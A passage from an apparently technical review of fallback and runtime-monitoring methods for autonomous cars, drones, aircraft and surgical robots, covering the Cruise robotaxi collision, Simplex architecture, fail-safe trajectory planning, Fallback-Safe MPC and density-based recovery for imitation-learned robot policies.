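With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% or less with the other two filters and 37% with no filter. The results come from a single maze, and Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random pushes, whereas a planner selects pushes to reach a goal.

### Monitors for surgical robots

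Thompson and colleagues' monitor tracks a research version of the da Vinci robot as it pulls soft tissue into a chosen shape. Five networks trained on simulated box-shaped objects each propose a movement, and the robot makes the average one. Disagreement among the networks at any one moment hardly separated successful attempts from failures. The change after the first movement was much more informative, because disagreement usually fell further in attempts that succeeded. If disagreement does not fall far enough, the robot hands over to a person, who finishes the task by remote control.

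In 40 trials on chicken and beef, the robot would have failed 21 times without help. An alarm based on disagreement about position missed only two of these failures (9.5%), which reduced the failure rate from 52.5% to 5%. It raised a false alarm in 21.1% of the trials that did not need help. A person took over in 23 trials, so the robot completed only 15 successfully by itself. In a further test with two arms and the same threshold, the alarm went off in seven of ten trials, although only one needed a person's help.

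An alarm based only on the change after the first movement comes before the robot has pulled the tissue far, so handing over is still fairly easy, but it cannot respond to a grip that slips later. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, monitor the whole task. Their network learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change over four steps, given the recent images and the commands to the robot.

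The network uses *flow matching*, a technique for gradually turning random noise into a realistic example, to generate a compressed version of the image four steps later. To check the image the camera actually recorded, the monitor runs the process in reverse and finds the noise it would have come from. An abnormal image leads to a noise value farther from the centre than a normal one does, so the monitor uses the squared distance from the centre as the alarm score.

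Huang and colleagues ran tests on two simulated tasks and two tasks using a physical robot with artificial tissue. For each task, they set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. This limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs if new runs are exchangeable with those 19.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). With a fixed camera, it raised no false alarms but detected only 148 failures (46.2%). Surgeons normally work with an endoscope, which is close to the tissue but does not move with the instrument, so results in a real operation may differ from both. The experimenters caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open or adding blood to the image. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 98.7% of these but only 87.8%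 of the 90 that arose naturally.

When Huang and colleagues used the same network's prediction error as the alarm score, it detected only 19.7% of the failures in the wrist view. This need not conflict with Cao and Bansal's results, because the two teams use the error differently. Several next images may be normal, so the error of a single prediction can be large when nothing is wrong. That makes it a poor alarm, although it can still help decide how cautious a filter should be.

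On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds when blood covered the image and 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. If a surgeon then needs five seconds to take control, the robot typically has to keep the patient safe for about six seconds. The monitor has no recovery behaviour, and its single score does not distinguish a lost grip from a blocked view. These two failures may call for different safe states.

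### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 a robotaxi's fallback made a collision much worse. Cruise (2024), the General Motors subsidiary that ran the car, published a law firm's investigation with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two documents.

On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at about 30 km/h, and a front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

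Just before the impact, the car's software stopped tracking the woman reliably. It used an inaccurate position for her and classified the crash as a side collision. The car was programmed to respond to a side collision by stopping in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop and started to pull over. The fallback worked as designed but relied on a wrong estimate, and Exponent found no failure of hardware or software.

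The car had better information from a side camera, which showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Resistance from her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. This mismatch, rather than recognition of a person, triggered the degraded mode that stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the degraded mode, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

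Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. It also calculated that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds earlier. The second movement is easier to judge, because Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without approval from a remote assistant, since a pedestrian it was tracking had been hit a few feet away and then disappeared from its tracking. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

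A rough calculation supports waiting. In the earlier motorway example, a car standing in a live lane had a 1% chance per hour of being hit, or about one in 2,000 over three minutes. If dragging a person is as bad as such a collision, pulling over at once is better than waiting three minutes for an assistant only when the chance that somebody is under the car is below one in 2,000. When a car has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian, there is no good basis for assuming the chance is that low.

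Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the recall affected 950 vehicles, which might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". In this case, having no fallback after the first stop would have been better than pulling over. Moving to the shoulder is usually preferable, but only if the car's model of its surroundings is right. After an event that puts this model in doubt, the better fallback is the one that depends on it least, which for a car that has already stopped is to stay still.

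## Planning so that a safe fallback always remains available

Whether a fallback works depends on the state in which it starts. Even perfect braking ends in a collision if it starts too close to an obstacle. The nominal controller therefore has to keep the machine in states from which the fallback still works, which restricts normal operation even when nothing has failed.

### The clear-distance speed rule

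The simplest restriction is a speed limit. Suppose a car's sensors show that the next 60 m of road are clear, and its fallback takes 0.5 s to start and then brakes at 6 m/s². At speed v, the car covers 0.5v metres before it starts braking and v²/12 metres while braking, so it can stop in time if

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 60.

Multiplying by 12 gives v² + 6v − 720 ≤ 0, which holds for speeds up to 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. At that speed the car travels 12 m during the delay and 48 m while braking. For a clear distance R, a delay τ and a deceleration a, the highest safe speed is

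v = √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ.

A car that has lost a long-range sensor has to slow down to meet this condition. To keep its fallback available, a car must meet the condition at all times, calculated with the fallback's delay and deceleration. If the fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², the maximum speed falls to 20 m/s, however strong the normal brakes are.

If fog halves the clear distance R to 30 m, the limit drops by about a third, to 16 m/s. If the road is also wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit is less than 14 m/s. The car has to slow down before it enters the fog. If it were still travelling at 24 m/s when an obstacle appeared 30 m ahead, it would brake to only 19 m/s before hitting it. Slowing from 24 to 16 m/s takes about 38 m, including the delay, so the car has enough room if it detects the fog bank from 60 m away.

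The clear distance R is the distance within which the sensors would reliably have detected an obstacle, so a camera that detects nothing in fog does not show that the road is empty. The formula also assumes that obstacles stand still. Stopping from 24 m/s takes 4.5 s, during which an oncoming vehicle at 10 m/s covers 45 m. On a single-track road, the car would therefore need 105 m of clear road instead of 60 m.

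The same reasoning limits the speed of a surgical tool. If a milling tool is 3 mm from a nerve and its only fallback is a surgeon who needs five seconds to take over, it can advance at no more than 0.6 mm/s. An automatic brake that stops the tool within 0.1 s would raise the limit to 30 mm/s. If the measured distance could be wrong by 1 mm, these limits fall to 0.4 and 20 mm/s.

### The Simplex architecture

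A speed limit is not enough for many machines because they can fail in too many ways. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a more general solution, the Simplex architecture, which has three components. A complex controller does the task well but has no guarantees. A simple controller keeps the system stable and safe, though it may perform worse. A decision module checks the state and the complex controller's proposed action, and switches to the simple controller if the action is unsafe.

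*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not change them, checks that the result is in order, and sets a time limit. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

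It may be impossible to check whether a command to a moving machine is correct, so Sha proposes checking whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after the command. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 m from a stationary lorry, and its simple controller can brake at 5 m/s². The complex controller sends a command every tenth of a second. If the command is to hold the speed, the car will be 41 m from the lorry at the next command and need 40 m to stop, so the module accepts it. If the command is to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will have just under 41 m left and need 41.2 m, so the module rejects it and the simple controller brakes.

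The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the older control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha's medical example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The patient is the component that nobody can verify, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient presses.

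Sha lists three properties that engineers have to prove: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple component or the switch, the simple component runs on time, and it works despite all the faults the design allows for. A second copy of the complex controller does not guarantee these properties. Copies of learned components can share the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, so Simplex pairs different algorithms or sensors.

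The hardest part is the switching rule, which engineers have to design for each system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The rule depends on the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, and that set is rarely easy to compute. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) divides the methods into three groups. In the first, engineers derive formulas in advance, which need little computing during operation. In the second, the machine proves each action safe as it runs, which gives the complex controller the most freedom but may take too long on a small onboard computer. In the third, engineers compute a fixed approximation of the recoverable set. The approximation has to lie inside the true set to be safe, so the module sometimes switches unnecessarily.

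### Storing a safe stop with every plan

In traffic, the recoverable set changes whenever another vehicle moves. A planner can avoid computing the whole set by finding and storing one safe stop at each step. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), every plan has an intended part, which the car follows until the next planning step, and a fail-safe part, which would then bring it to a safe state. The planner checks the whole plan against every place that other road users could reach, and the car starts the plan only if it passes. If the planner finds no acceptable plan at the next step, the car follows the fail-safe part of the previous plan.

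Suppose a car at 20 m/s plans every half second and can brake at 5 m/s², with a stationary van 62 m ahead. Each plan covers 10 m of normal driving and then 40 m of braking to a stop, so it needs 50 m of clear road. The first plan passes, and so does the second, made when the van is 52 m away. The third fails because only 42 m are left, so the car carries out the stop it stored with the second plan and comes to rest 2 m from the van.

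The guarantee follows by induction. If the car has a verified stop at one step, it either finds a new plan with its own verified stop or follows the stop it already has, so it still has a safe course at the next step. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) states two assumptions behind this argument. The car must start in a state from which it can stay safe, and the region that other road users could reach must be computed exactly or overestimated.

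The method also covers cases where the planner runs out of time. In *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019), if the car has not found a new plan by the deadline, it brakes within the region already checked for the previous plan. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017) proves safety for stationary obstacles by allowing for planning time, stopping time and the difference between a simple model of the car and a more realistic one. It supports the proof with 1,000 simulations with randomly placed obstacles.

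Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, applied the idea to a BMW 7-series test car. Their planner chooses a comfortable route based on what other drivers will probably do, while a separate check considers everything they could legally do. The region those drivers could reach grows quickly with time and soon covers most of the road. The planner therefore keeps only the early, safe part of the intended route and attaches a fail-safe trajectory at the *time-to-react*, the last moment at which a collision-free escape is guaranteed.

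Researchers also fed the test car random steering and acceleration commands to see whether the fail-safe trajectories would keep it safe. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports that, in a related test on recorded city traffic, the vehicle followed only safe trajectories even when its planner did not take other road users into account. This is good evidence that the safety comes from the verification and does not depend on the quality of the planner.

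The check can fail if another driver, such as one who runs a red light, moves outside the predicted region. Pek and Althoff's prediction adjusts to individual drivers who misbehave, and they argue that if a collision still occurs, it will be possible to show that someone else broke the rules. That would help the manufacturer in court but would not protect the passengers. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) adds that the car must have perceived every object, that the trajectory must match the car's real position, and that the tyres must have enough grip. If the perception system failed a second before anyone noticed, the last few stored stops may all be based on false data.

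Starting the escape at the last possible moment reduces unnecessary interventions but makes this problem worse, because it leaves no spare distance if the alarm is late. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 20 m during a one-second delay.

### Staying safe and coming to rest

A system can remain in a safe set without reaching an MRC. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *control-invariant set* as one in which, for every state x, some permitted input u keeps the next state f(x, u) inside the set. A car that follows traffic at a safe distance can stay in such a set for hours without stopping, and a hovering drone stays in one until its battery runs out.

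A fallback must reach a target set within a fixed number of steps, meet every constraint on the way, and then stay in that set. The planner therefore has to look far enough ahead. With a 0.5 s delay before braking at 6 m/s², a planner that looks 3 s ahead can plan a complete stop only from 15 m/s or less, even if the road is clear for a kilometre.

Designers can shorten the plan by letting it end while the car is still moving, in a state from which braking will keep it safe. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this, but the shorter plan relies on the assumption that other drivers will not behave very irrationally or try to cause a crash after the plan ends.

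### How Fallback-Safe MPC works

A stored stopping manoeuvre protects the car when its next plan fails, but only if the car can still determine its position. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) extends the idea to perception failures. It builds on *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first, and then plans again from the new state.

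The designers start with the information that will still be accurate after a failure. A learned vision system estimates the full state x as x̂, but this estimate may become arbitrarily bad. A *fallback measurement*, y = g(x), stays accurate but covers only part of the state. For a drone, it might give speed and tilt but not position.

Next they choose a *recovery set*, in which the machine can stay safe using y alone. A recovery policy π maps each measurement to an input, and for every state x in the recovery set and every allowed disturbance w, such as a gust of wind,

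f(x, π(g(x)), w) must also lie in the recovery set.

For a delivery drone, the recovery set can be the states in which it has landed in a field and stopped moving, and the recovery policy is to leave the motors off. The drone no longer needs to detect obstacles because it isn't flying.

The designers then set a bound on the perception error, e = x − x̂, that they will tolerate in normal operation. A larger bound makes the controller drive more cautiously, because it has to allow for more uncertainty, but a smaller bound triggers the fallback more often.

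At every step, the controller plans two sequences of inputs together, one for the task and one for the fallback. It computes every state the fallback could reach under any error within the bound and any allowed disturbance. All of these states must satisfy the safety constraints, and those reached after T + 1 steps must also lie in the recovery set. The fallback inputs may depend only on y.

Both sequences must also start with the same input, because the controller applies it before it is clear whether perception is about to fail. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the machine has already taken the first step of the fallback and can continue with the rest. When the machine reaches the recovery set, the recovery policy takes over.

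An example with partly invented figures shows how this restricts normal driving. Suppose an aircraft taxis on a runway whose edges are 6 m from the centreline. The error bounds are 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading, and the fallback brakes at 1 m/s² without steering. From 5 m/s, the aircraft stops in 12.5 m. If it appears to point straight ahead but is 7° off, it drifts sideways by 1.5 m while braking. Adding the 1.3 m position error gives 2.8 m, so its estimated position must stay within 3.2 m of the centreline. This permitted strip narrows as speed increases, and above about 8.8 m/s no estimated position guarantees that the aircraft will stop on the runway. Halving both error bounds would raise the top speed to about 13 m/s, but the monitor would have to react to errors half as large.

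Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine always satisfies its constraints if a plan exists at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first error beyond the bound. They use conformal calibration to limit the chance of a late alarm. With n recorded runs in which perception failed and a chosen risk δ, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1). For 99 runs and a risk of 5%, it is at least 94%. The guarantee weakens by an unknown amount if conditions change after calibration.

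### The quadrotor and aircraft tests

Sinha and colleagues illustrated the planner with a simulated four-rotor drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone had sensors for tilt and velocity, and a vision system that estimated its position to within a few centimetres until the vision system failed and began to output random positions. Wind could push the drone sideways at about 0.33 m/s.

In one test, a drone's vision failed while it was landing. Its fallback was to climb away into open space, and Fallback-Safe MPC always kept the drone high enough to do this. Under an ordinary controller that assumed reliable vision, the drone crashed into the ground.

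In the other test, the drone had to cross a road and could make an emergency landing on either side, but not on the road. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing on the near side available and slowed the drone before the road. The drone crossed once the controller found a plan that could reach the far side without vision. With a controller that looked for a landing place only after the failure, the drone had to crash-land on the road. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how the system handles late or false alarms.

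In the aircraft test, a simulated aircraft taxied at a constant target speed while a network estimated its heading and distance from the centreline. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. Each run began in clear weather, but rain, snow or other poor conditions could set in at a random time. The fallback was to brake to a stop, using only the speed from the aircraft's internal sensors. The test included a realistic monitor, which used the reconstruction error of a second network as its alarm score.

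Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on another 900. The rate of missed perception failures stayed within the proven bound at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms at permitted risks as low as 5%. At a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the runs they show. In more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would otherwise have failed, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

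The calibration and test runs drew their weather from the same distribution, so the monitor had been calibrated on rain even though the vision network had not been trained on it. The test therefore supports using a few trial runs to calibrate the monitor before deployment in a new place, such as an airport on another continent. It does not show that the monitor would detect a hazard missing from those trials.

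### The measurement that has to stay accurate

Fallback-Safe MPC assumes that y is always exact. In practice, the sensors that supply y can also fail, sometimes for the same reason as the vision system. If an aircraft brakes on ice and its wheels lock, a wheel sensor reads zero while the aircraft is still sliding.

Other errors grow with time. If a drone computes its velocity from an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 m/s², its velocity estimate is off by 0.5 m/s after 10 seconds, and its position estimate is off by 2.5 m. After a minute, the errors are 3 m/s and 90 m. The drone can therefore rely on such a sensor only for a short fallback.

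The assumption is therefore much easier to defend for some recovery sets than for others. A landed drone keeps its motors off whatever its sensors read, so y has to be accurate only until the drone is on the ground. Likewise, a car needs accurate readings only until its parking brake is on. A drone that has climbed away from a failed landing is still flying and needs accurate readings until somebody brings it down. Designers who can choose should prefer a recovery set in which the machine needs no measurements.

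Surgical robots often lack such a set. A robot that loses its camera while holding a vessel may still keep the force in its jaws within limits, but the measurement it falls back on doesn't show whether it still holds the vessel, which matters most to the patient. Changing the order of the steps can help. If the robot clips a vessel before cutting it, it can later open its jaws and withdraw without causing bleeding.

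### An emergency stop that needs no electronics

A car can also prepare a stop before a failure that needs no measurements afterwards. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020) describes a hydraulic system that can brake a car after all its electronics have failed. A tank stores brake fluid under pressure. While the electronics work, they adjust a valve every 0.25 s to give the best deceleration for the current situation, between 1 and 9 m/s². They also send a constant signal to show they are working. If the signal stops, the valve stays at its last setting and the fluid flows through it to the brakes. The system holds the steering wheel at its current angle with moderate force, so a human driver could still turn it. Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a prototype into a VW Golf.

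The best deceleration depends on what is around the car. If another car is close behind and a busy road crosses ahead, the car must brake gently enough to avoid a rear-end collision but hard enough to stop before the crossing. The failure could happen at any point in the next quarter of a second, and at 24 m/s that alone shifts the stopping point by up to 6 m. The valve also takes up to 0.08 s to move, so it may be between two settings when the failure happens. Duerr and colleagues' program averages the risk over all these possibilities and selects the deceleration with the lowest average. It takes about 11% of the computing time of a direct calculation, which matters for a system that will rarely be needed.

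After the electronics fail, the car can't react to anything. Braking from 24 m/s at 4 m/s², it takes six seconds and 72 m to stop, during which a pedestrian may step out. The fixed steering angle suits a constant bend, but if a bend with a radius of 1,000 m ends just as the electronics fail, the car finishes about 2.6 m off its intended path. The system also doesn't protect against perception errors. If the software wrongly classifies the road as clear and keeps sending its signal, the brakes never engage, and if the electronics then fail, the valve setting is based on the same mistake. The system is best used as a last resort, behind a fallback that can still sense the car's surroundings.

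### Driving only where a fallback exists

Designers can also exclude places where no acceptable fallback exists. Brettin and colleagues apply this to cars that a remote operator drives over a mobile network. If the connection fails while an operator is steering an automated car through a construction site it can't handle alone, the car has to rely on its automated driving system, which wasn't designed for construction sites.

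Braking in a straight line can be an unsafe fallback. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers reached this conclusion by simulating a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked with another vehicle behind it. They varied the car's deceleration and the following driver's reaction time.

They therefore propose to permit remote driving only where the car can perform an MRM without the operator, using a system built solely for MRMs. This removes the need for a perfectly reliable mobile connection, which no car manufacturer could guarantee because manufacturers do not control the network. Remote driving can still extend the ODD, but only to conditions in which the MRM system works. At a construction site, that system would have to detect workers and barriers well enough to stop safely, but it would not have to find a way through.

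Under this proposal, a car may leave the permitted area without detecting it, for example when rain gets heavier, and then have no dependable fallback. Brettin and colleagues worked through an example but did not test the concept on a road. They acknowledge that people might accept the risk in some emergencies, such as a rescue during a natural disaster.

The rule also makes sense for fully automated cars. A long bridge without a shoulder might be acceptable at night, when stopping in the lane is less dangerous, but not at rush hour. For a surgical robot, the equivalent would be to permit a risky step only while the staff and tools needed to take over are in place.

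### Fallback goals from language and vision models

The methods above need a person to define the safe places in advance, which is difficult for a drone that may have to land anywhere in a city. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, a system that uses general-purpose AI models to find landing places during the flight (*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*).

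During normal operation, a vision-language model receives a camera image and a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and marks suitable points, which the system stores as positions in space. A language model also lists general dangers, such as being near a person or high temperatures. An *embedding model* turns text into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The system uses these numbers to measure how close a description of each place is to each danger. It calls a place unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than descriptions of safe scenes usually are. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, an ordinary path planner looks for a route that avoids obstacles and unsafe places and ends at one of the stored points.

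Finding goals and listing dangers before an alarm saves time when one occurs. On a physical drone, finding goals took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing dangers took between 4 and 16 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, the drone needed 1.3 seconds to plan a route. For the car with 60 m of clear road, holding its speed for an extra 1.3 seconds would lower its maximum safe speed from 24 to about 18 m/s. Waiting another 5.8 seconds for new goals would lower it to about 7 m/s. A car should therefore start braking immediately and use the new plan only to improve on that stop.

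Ganai and colleagues compared their danger check with reasoning models that judged each scene directly. Each score below is the average of a method's accuracy on dangerous scenes and its accuracy on safe scenes.

| Method | Boat (synthetic data) | Car (synthetic data) | Walking robot (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
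| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FORTRESS had the best score in every column, but with a different embedding model each time. A designer who chose Voyage AI for its result on boats would have had a worse check on the walking robot than either reasoning model provided. Even the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the dangerous scenes with the walking robot. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, but the designer would still have to choose one before knowing how it performs in the new setting.

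In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed safe routes to roofs in more than 90% of cases. A version that ignored dangers other than collisions flew too close to people and fire engines, while one that avoided every detected object often found no route. The physical drone also completed safe landings, but it got its position from external motion-capture cameras, which a drone over a real city would not have.

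The main objection to this fallback is that it depends on learned components, just as the nominal controller does. The vision-language model sometimes marked roofs with people or cars on them as possible goals. The danger check would have to reject these, but it relies on learned object detectors that can be inaccurate from far away. Smoke that causes the drone's normal vision to fail may cause all of these components to fail at once. FORTRESS also allows normal flight in places from which the drone cannot reach a stored goal, so there may be no safe route when the alarm comes. Zheng and colleagues find the same gap across the field, where designers typically have formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely mostly on tests for unfamiliar situations.

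*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) gives the model less freedom. When a ship's monitor raises an alarm, a vision-language model receives the camera image with numbered manoeuvres drawn on it and selects one. If its answer is invalid, or several answers produce no majority, the ship holds its position. If conventional software has already checked every option, the model can at worst choose a poor manoeuvre from a safe list. This is the Simplex principle again, with the language model as the complex controller. But holding position is a bad fallback if another ship is heading for the same spot, and a valid but wrong answer does not trigger the fallback.

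### The cost in speed and availability

All these methods give up some performance on every trip or operation to prepare for a rare failure. One effect is that tasks take longer. If a gentler fallback lowers a car's maximum speed from 24 to 20 m/s, a 5 km journey takes 42 seconds longer. A surgical robot that cuts slowly enough for a surgeon to intervene keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer, which carries its own risk.

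Caution about other road users also requires more space. Suppose two cars are travelling at 24 m/s, and the one behind needs 0.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s². The follower needs a gap of 24 m if the car in front might brake at 8 m/s², but only 12 m if the designers assume that it will brake no harder than 6 m/s². The larger gap is safer until another driver moves into it. The follower then has no valid new plan and may start its stored stop in moving traffic, although the other driver would probably have caused no harm.

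Unnecessary stops are a more serious problem, because a stopped car is itself a hazard. Fallback-Safe MPC cannot return to normal control after an alarm, so every stop is final. An aircraft on a quiet runway can wait for somebody to restart it. In the San Francisco power failure, nearly all of Waymo's long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. If the cars had been unable to resume without help, staff would have had to deal with every one of those stops.

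Driving more slowly is usually the less disruptive way to improve safety. It makes every trip slightly longer, but gives the car more time to check whether an alarm is real before it has to stop. Very cautious planning combined with a sensitive monitor can instead leave more cars standing in traffic than the original failures would have.

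## Steering back to familiar states with a density model

Most of the planners above need a person to define the recovery set in advance. A controller trained to imitate people can instead use the states its demonstrators visited, because it is most likely to work there. Steering back to those states is meant to restore the conditions for the task, but it may or may not make the machine safe.

Such a controller usually comes from *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record people doing a task and train a network, the cloned policy, to reproduce the person's action for each recorded image. The network is slightly wrong at every step, and each error can carry the robot a little further from the recorded states, where the next error is likely to be larger. A knock can also push the robot away from those states suddenly. Careful demonstrators rarely stray, so the recordings contain few examples of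 how to get back. On one set of tasks in the benchmark *RoboRecover* (2026), six policies each succeeded at least 85% of the time from normal starts, but the best succeeded only 64% of the time after a deviation.

### Turning a camera image into a direction

In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) added a recovery policy to one trained by behavioural cloning, without recording any demonstrations of recovery. Their robot arm moves its gripper by small translations in three dimensions, in view of a fixed camera.

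The method starts with an encoder E, a network that turns each image s into three numbers, z = E(s). If an action a changes the image from s to s′, the encoder should satisfy

E(s′) = E(s) + a.

When the gripper moves 2 cm to the left, the encoder's three output numbers have to change by the same 2 cm. Training minimises the squared difference between the change in these numbers and the gripper's movement, over many recorded movements. In practice, the encoder learns to output the gripper's position. It needed only six recordings, totalling 1,741 steps, in which the arm moved around the whole workspace and handled the object. Because the recordings were varied, the encoder learned to ignore where the object was.

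A second network then estimates how common each gripper position was in the demonstrations. It outputs a mixture of bell curves with weights wᵢ, centres μᵢ and widths σᵢ, so the density at z is

ρ(z) = Σ wᵢ N(z; μᵢ, σᵢ).

A density over three coordinates avoids the problems of a density over raw pixels. The network receives the gripper's state (open or closed) and the first image of the run, which shows where the object is. It can't use the current image, which shows the gripper, because it would learn to put all the density at the gripper's position and every position would look familiar.

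The recovery action is η∇ρ(z), where the gradient ∇ρ points in the direction of fastest increase in density and η sets the step size. A shift in z is the same as a shift of the gripper, so the gradient can serve directly as a command to the robot.

Finally, the robot blends the two controllers. The cloned policy gets a share

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ + ε)/τ))

of the command, and the recovery action gets the rest. Reichlin and colleagues give an offset ε of 2.0 and a temperature τ of 0.5.

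As printed, this formula does not work if ρ is an ordinary density. A density is never negative, so (ρ + 2)/0.5 is at least 4, and the recovery action gets at most 2% of the command however far the robot has strayed. The formula works if ρ is the logarithm of the density, which can be negative. The two controllers then have equal shares at a log-density of −2, and the cloned policy's share falls to 2% at −4. The plus sign could also be a misprint, since subtracting the offset would give the cloned policy a 2% share where the density is zero. The robot recovered well in the experiments, so its software probably differed from the printed formula in one of these ways.

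Even with the right formula, blending can make the two policies' actions cancel out. If the cloned policy would move the gripper 1 cm to the left and the recovery policy would move it 1 cm to the right, weighting them equally leaves the gripper where it is.

### The gradient far from the data

The recovery action can also use the gradient of either the density or its logarithm. The two gradients point the same way, but far from the data their sizes differ enormously. Statisticians call the gradient of the log-density the *score function*. Diffusion models, which generate images and robot actions by removing noise step by step, learn this function directly, as *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) explains.

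Suppose the demonstrated positions along a line follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm. At x cm from the centre, the density p is 0.399 × exp(−x²/2). Its gradient has size x × p, and the gradient of its logarithm has size x.

| Distance from the centre | Density | Size of plain gradient | Size of log-density gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 cm | 0.054 | 0.108 | 2 |
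| 3 cm | 0.0044 | 0.013 | 3 |
| 5 cm | 0.0000015 | 0.0000074 | 5 |

The plain gradient is more than 30,000 times weaker at 5 cm than at 1 cm. Suppose the robot takes ten commands a second, and engineers choose η so that it moves half a centimetre per command when it is 1 cm from the centre. From 5 cm away, it would need nearly nine minutes to cover the first millimetre and about 24 minutes to get within 1 cm. At 15 cm, the density is too small for the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, so the computer rounds it to zero and the robot can no longer tell which direction to move.

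If the software uses the logarithm for the shares but not for the recovery action, a robot 5 cm from its data stops, because the cloned policy has almost no share of the command and the recovery action is almost zero. Stopping is harmless for an arm above a table, but in a patient it recreates the problem of the frozen needle.

With the log-density gradient and the same step at 1 cm, each command halves the distance, so the robot gets from 5 cm to within 1 cm in three commands. The first command moves it 2.5 cm in a tenth of a second. The log-density gradient therefore needs a speed limit, because it produces the largest steps when the robot appears farthest from its data, which is also when its position estimate is most doubtful.

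The balance between the two controllers also depends on the choice of units. Measuring the line in metres instead of centimetres multiplies the density by 100 and adds 4.6 to its logarithm. With the published offset, the distance at which the controllers have equal shares grows from about 1.5 cm to 3.4 cm, even though the robot is the same. Anyone who reuses the method has to tune the offset again.

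### What the robot experiments found

The main task was to pick up a small plastic cylinder and drop it into a larger one. People demonstrated it 120 times by remote control. The cloned policy succeeded in 5 of 20 trials on its own and in 11 of 20 with recovery. If recovery made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so this result alone is weak evidence that recovery helps.

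The second comparison is more convincing and closer to what a fallback has to do. The experimenters put the cylinder where the cloned policy normally succeeded, then moved the gripper in a random direction at the start. After this, the cloned policy completed 10% of the trials alone and 70% with recovery. With recovery it also grasped the cylinder every time, so the remaining failures happened later in the task. If this test also had 20 trials, recovery raised the successes from 2 to 14, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

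Recovery also compensated for bad training data. When Reichlin and colleagues shifted all recorded actions by one time step, the cloned policy never succeeded alone but completed half the trials with recovery.

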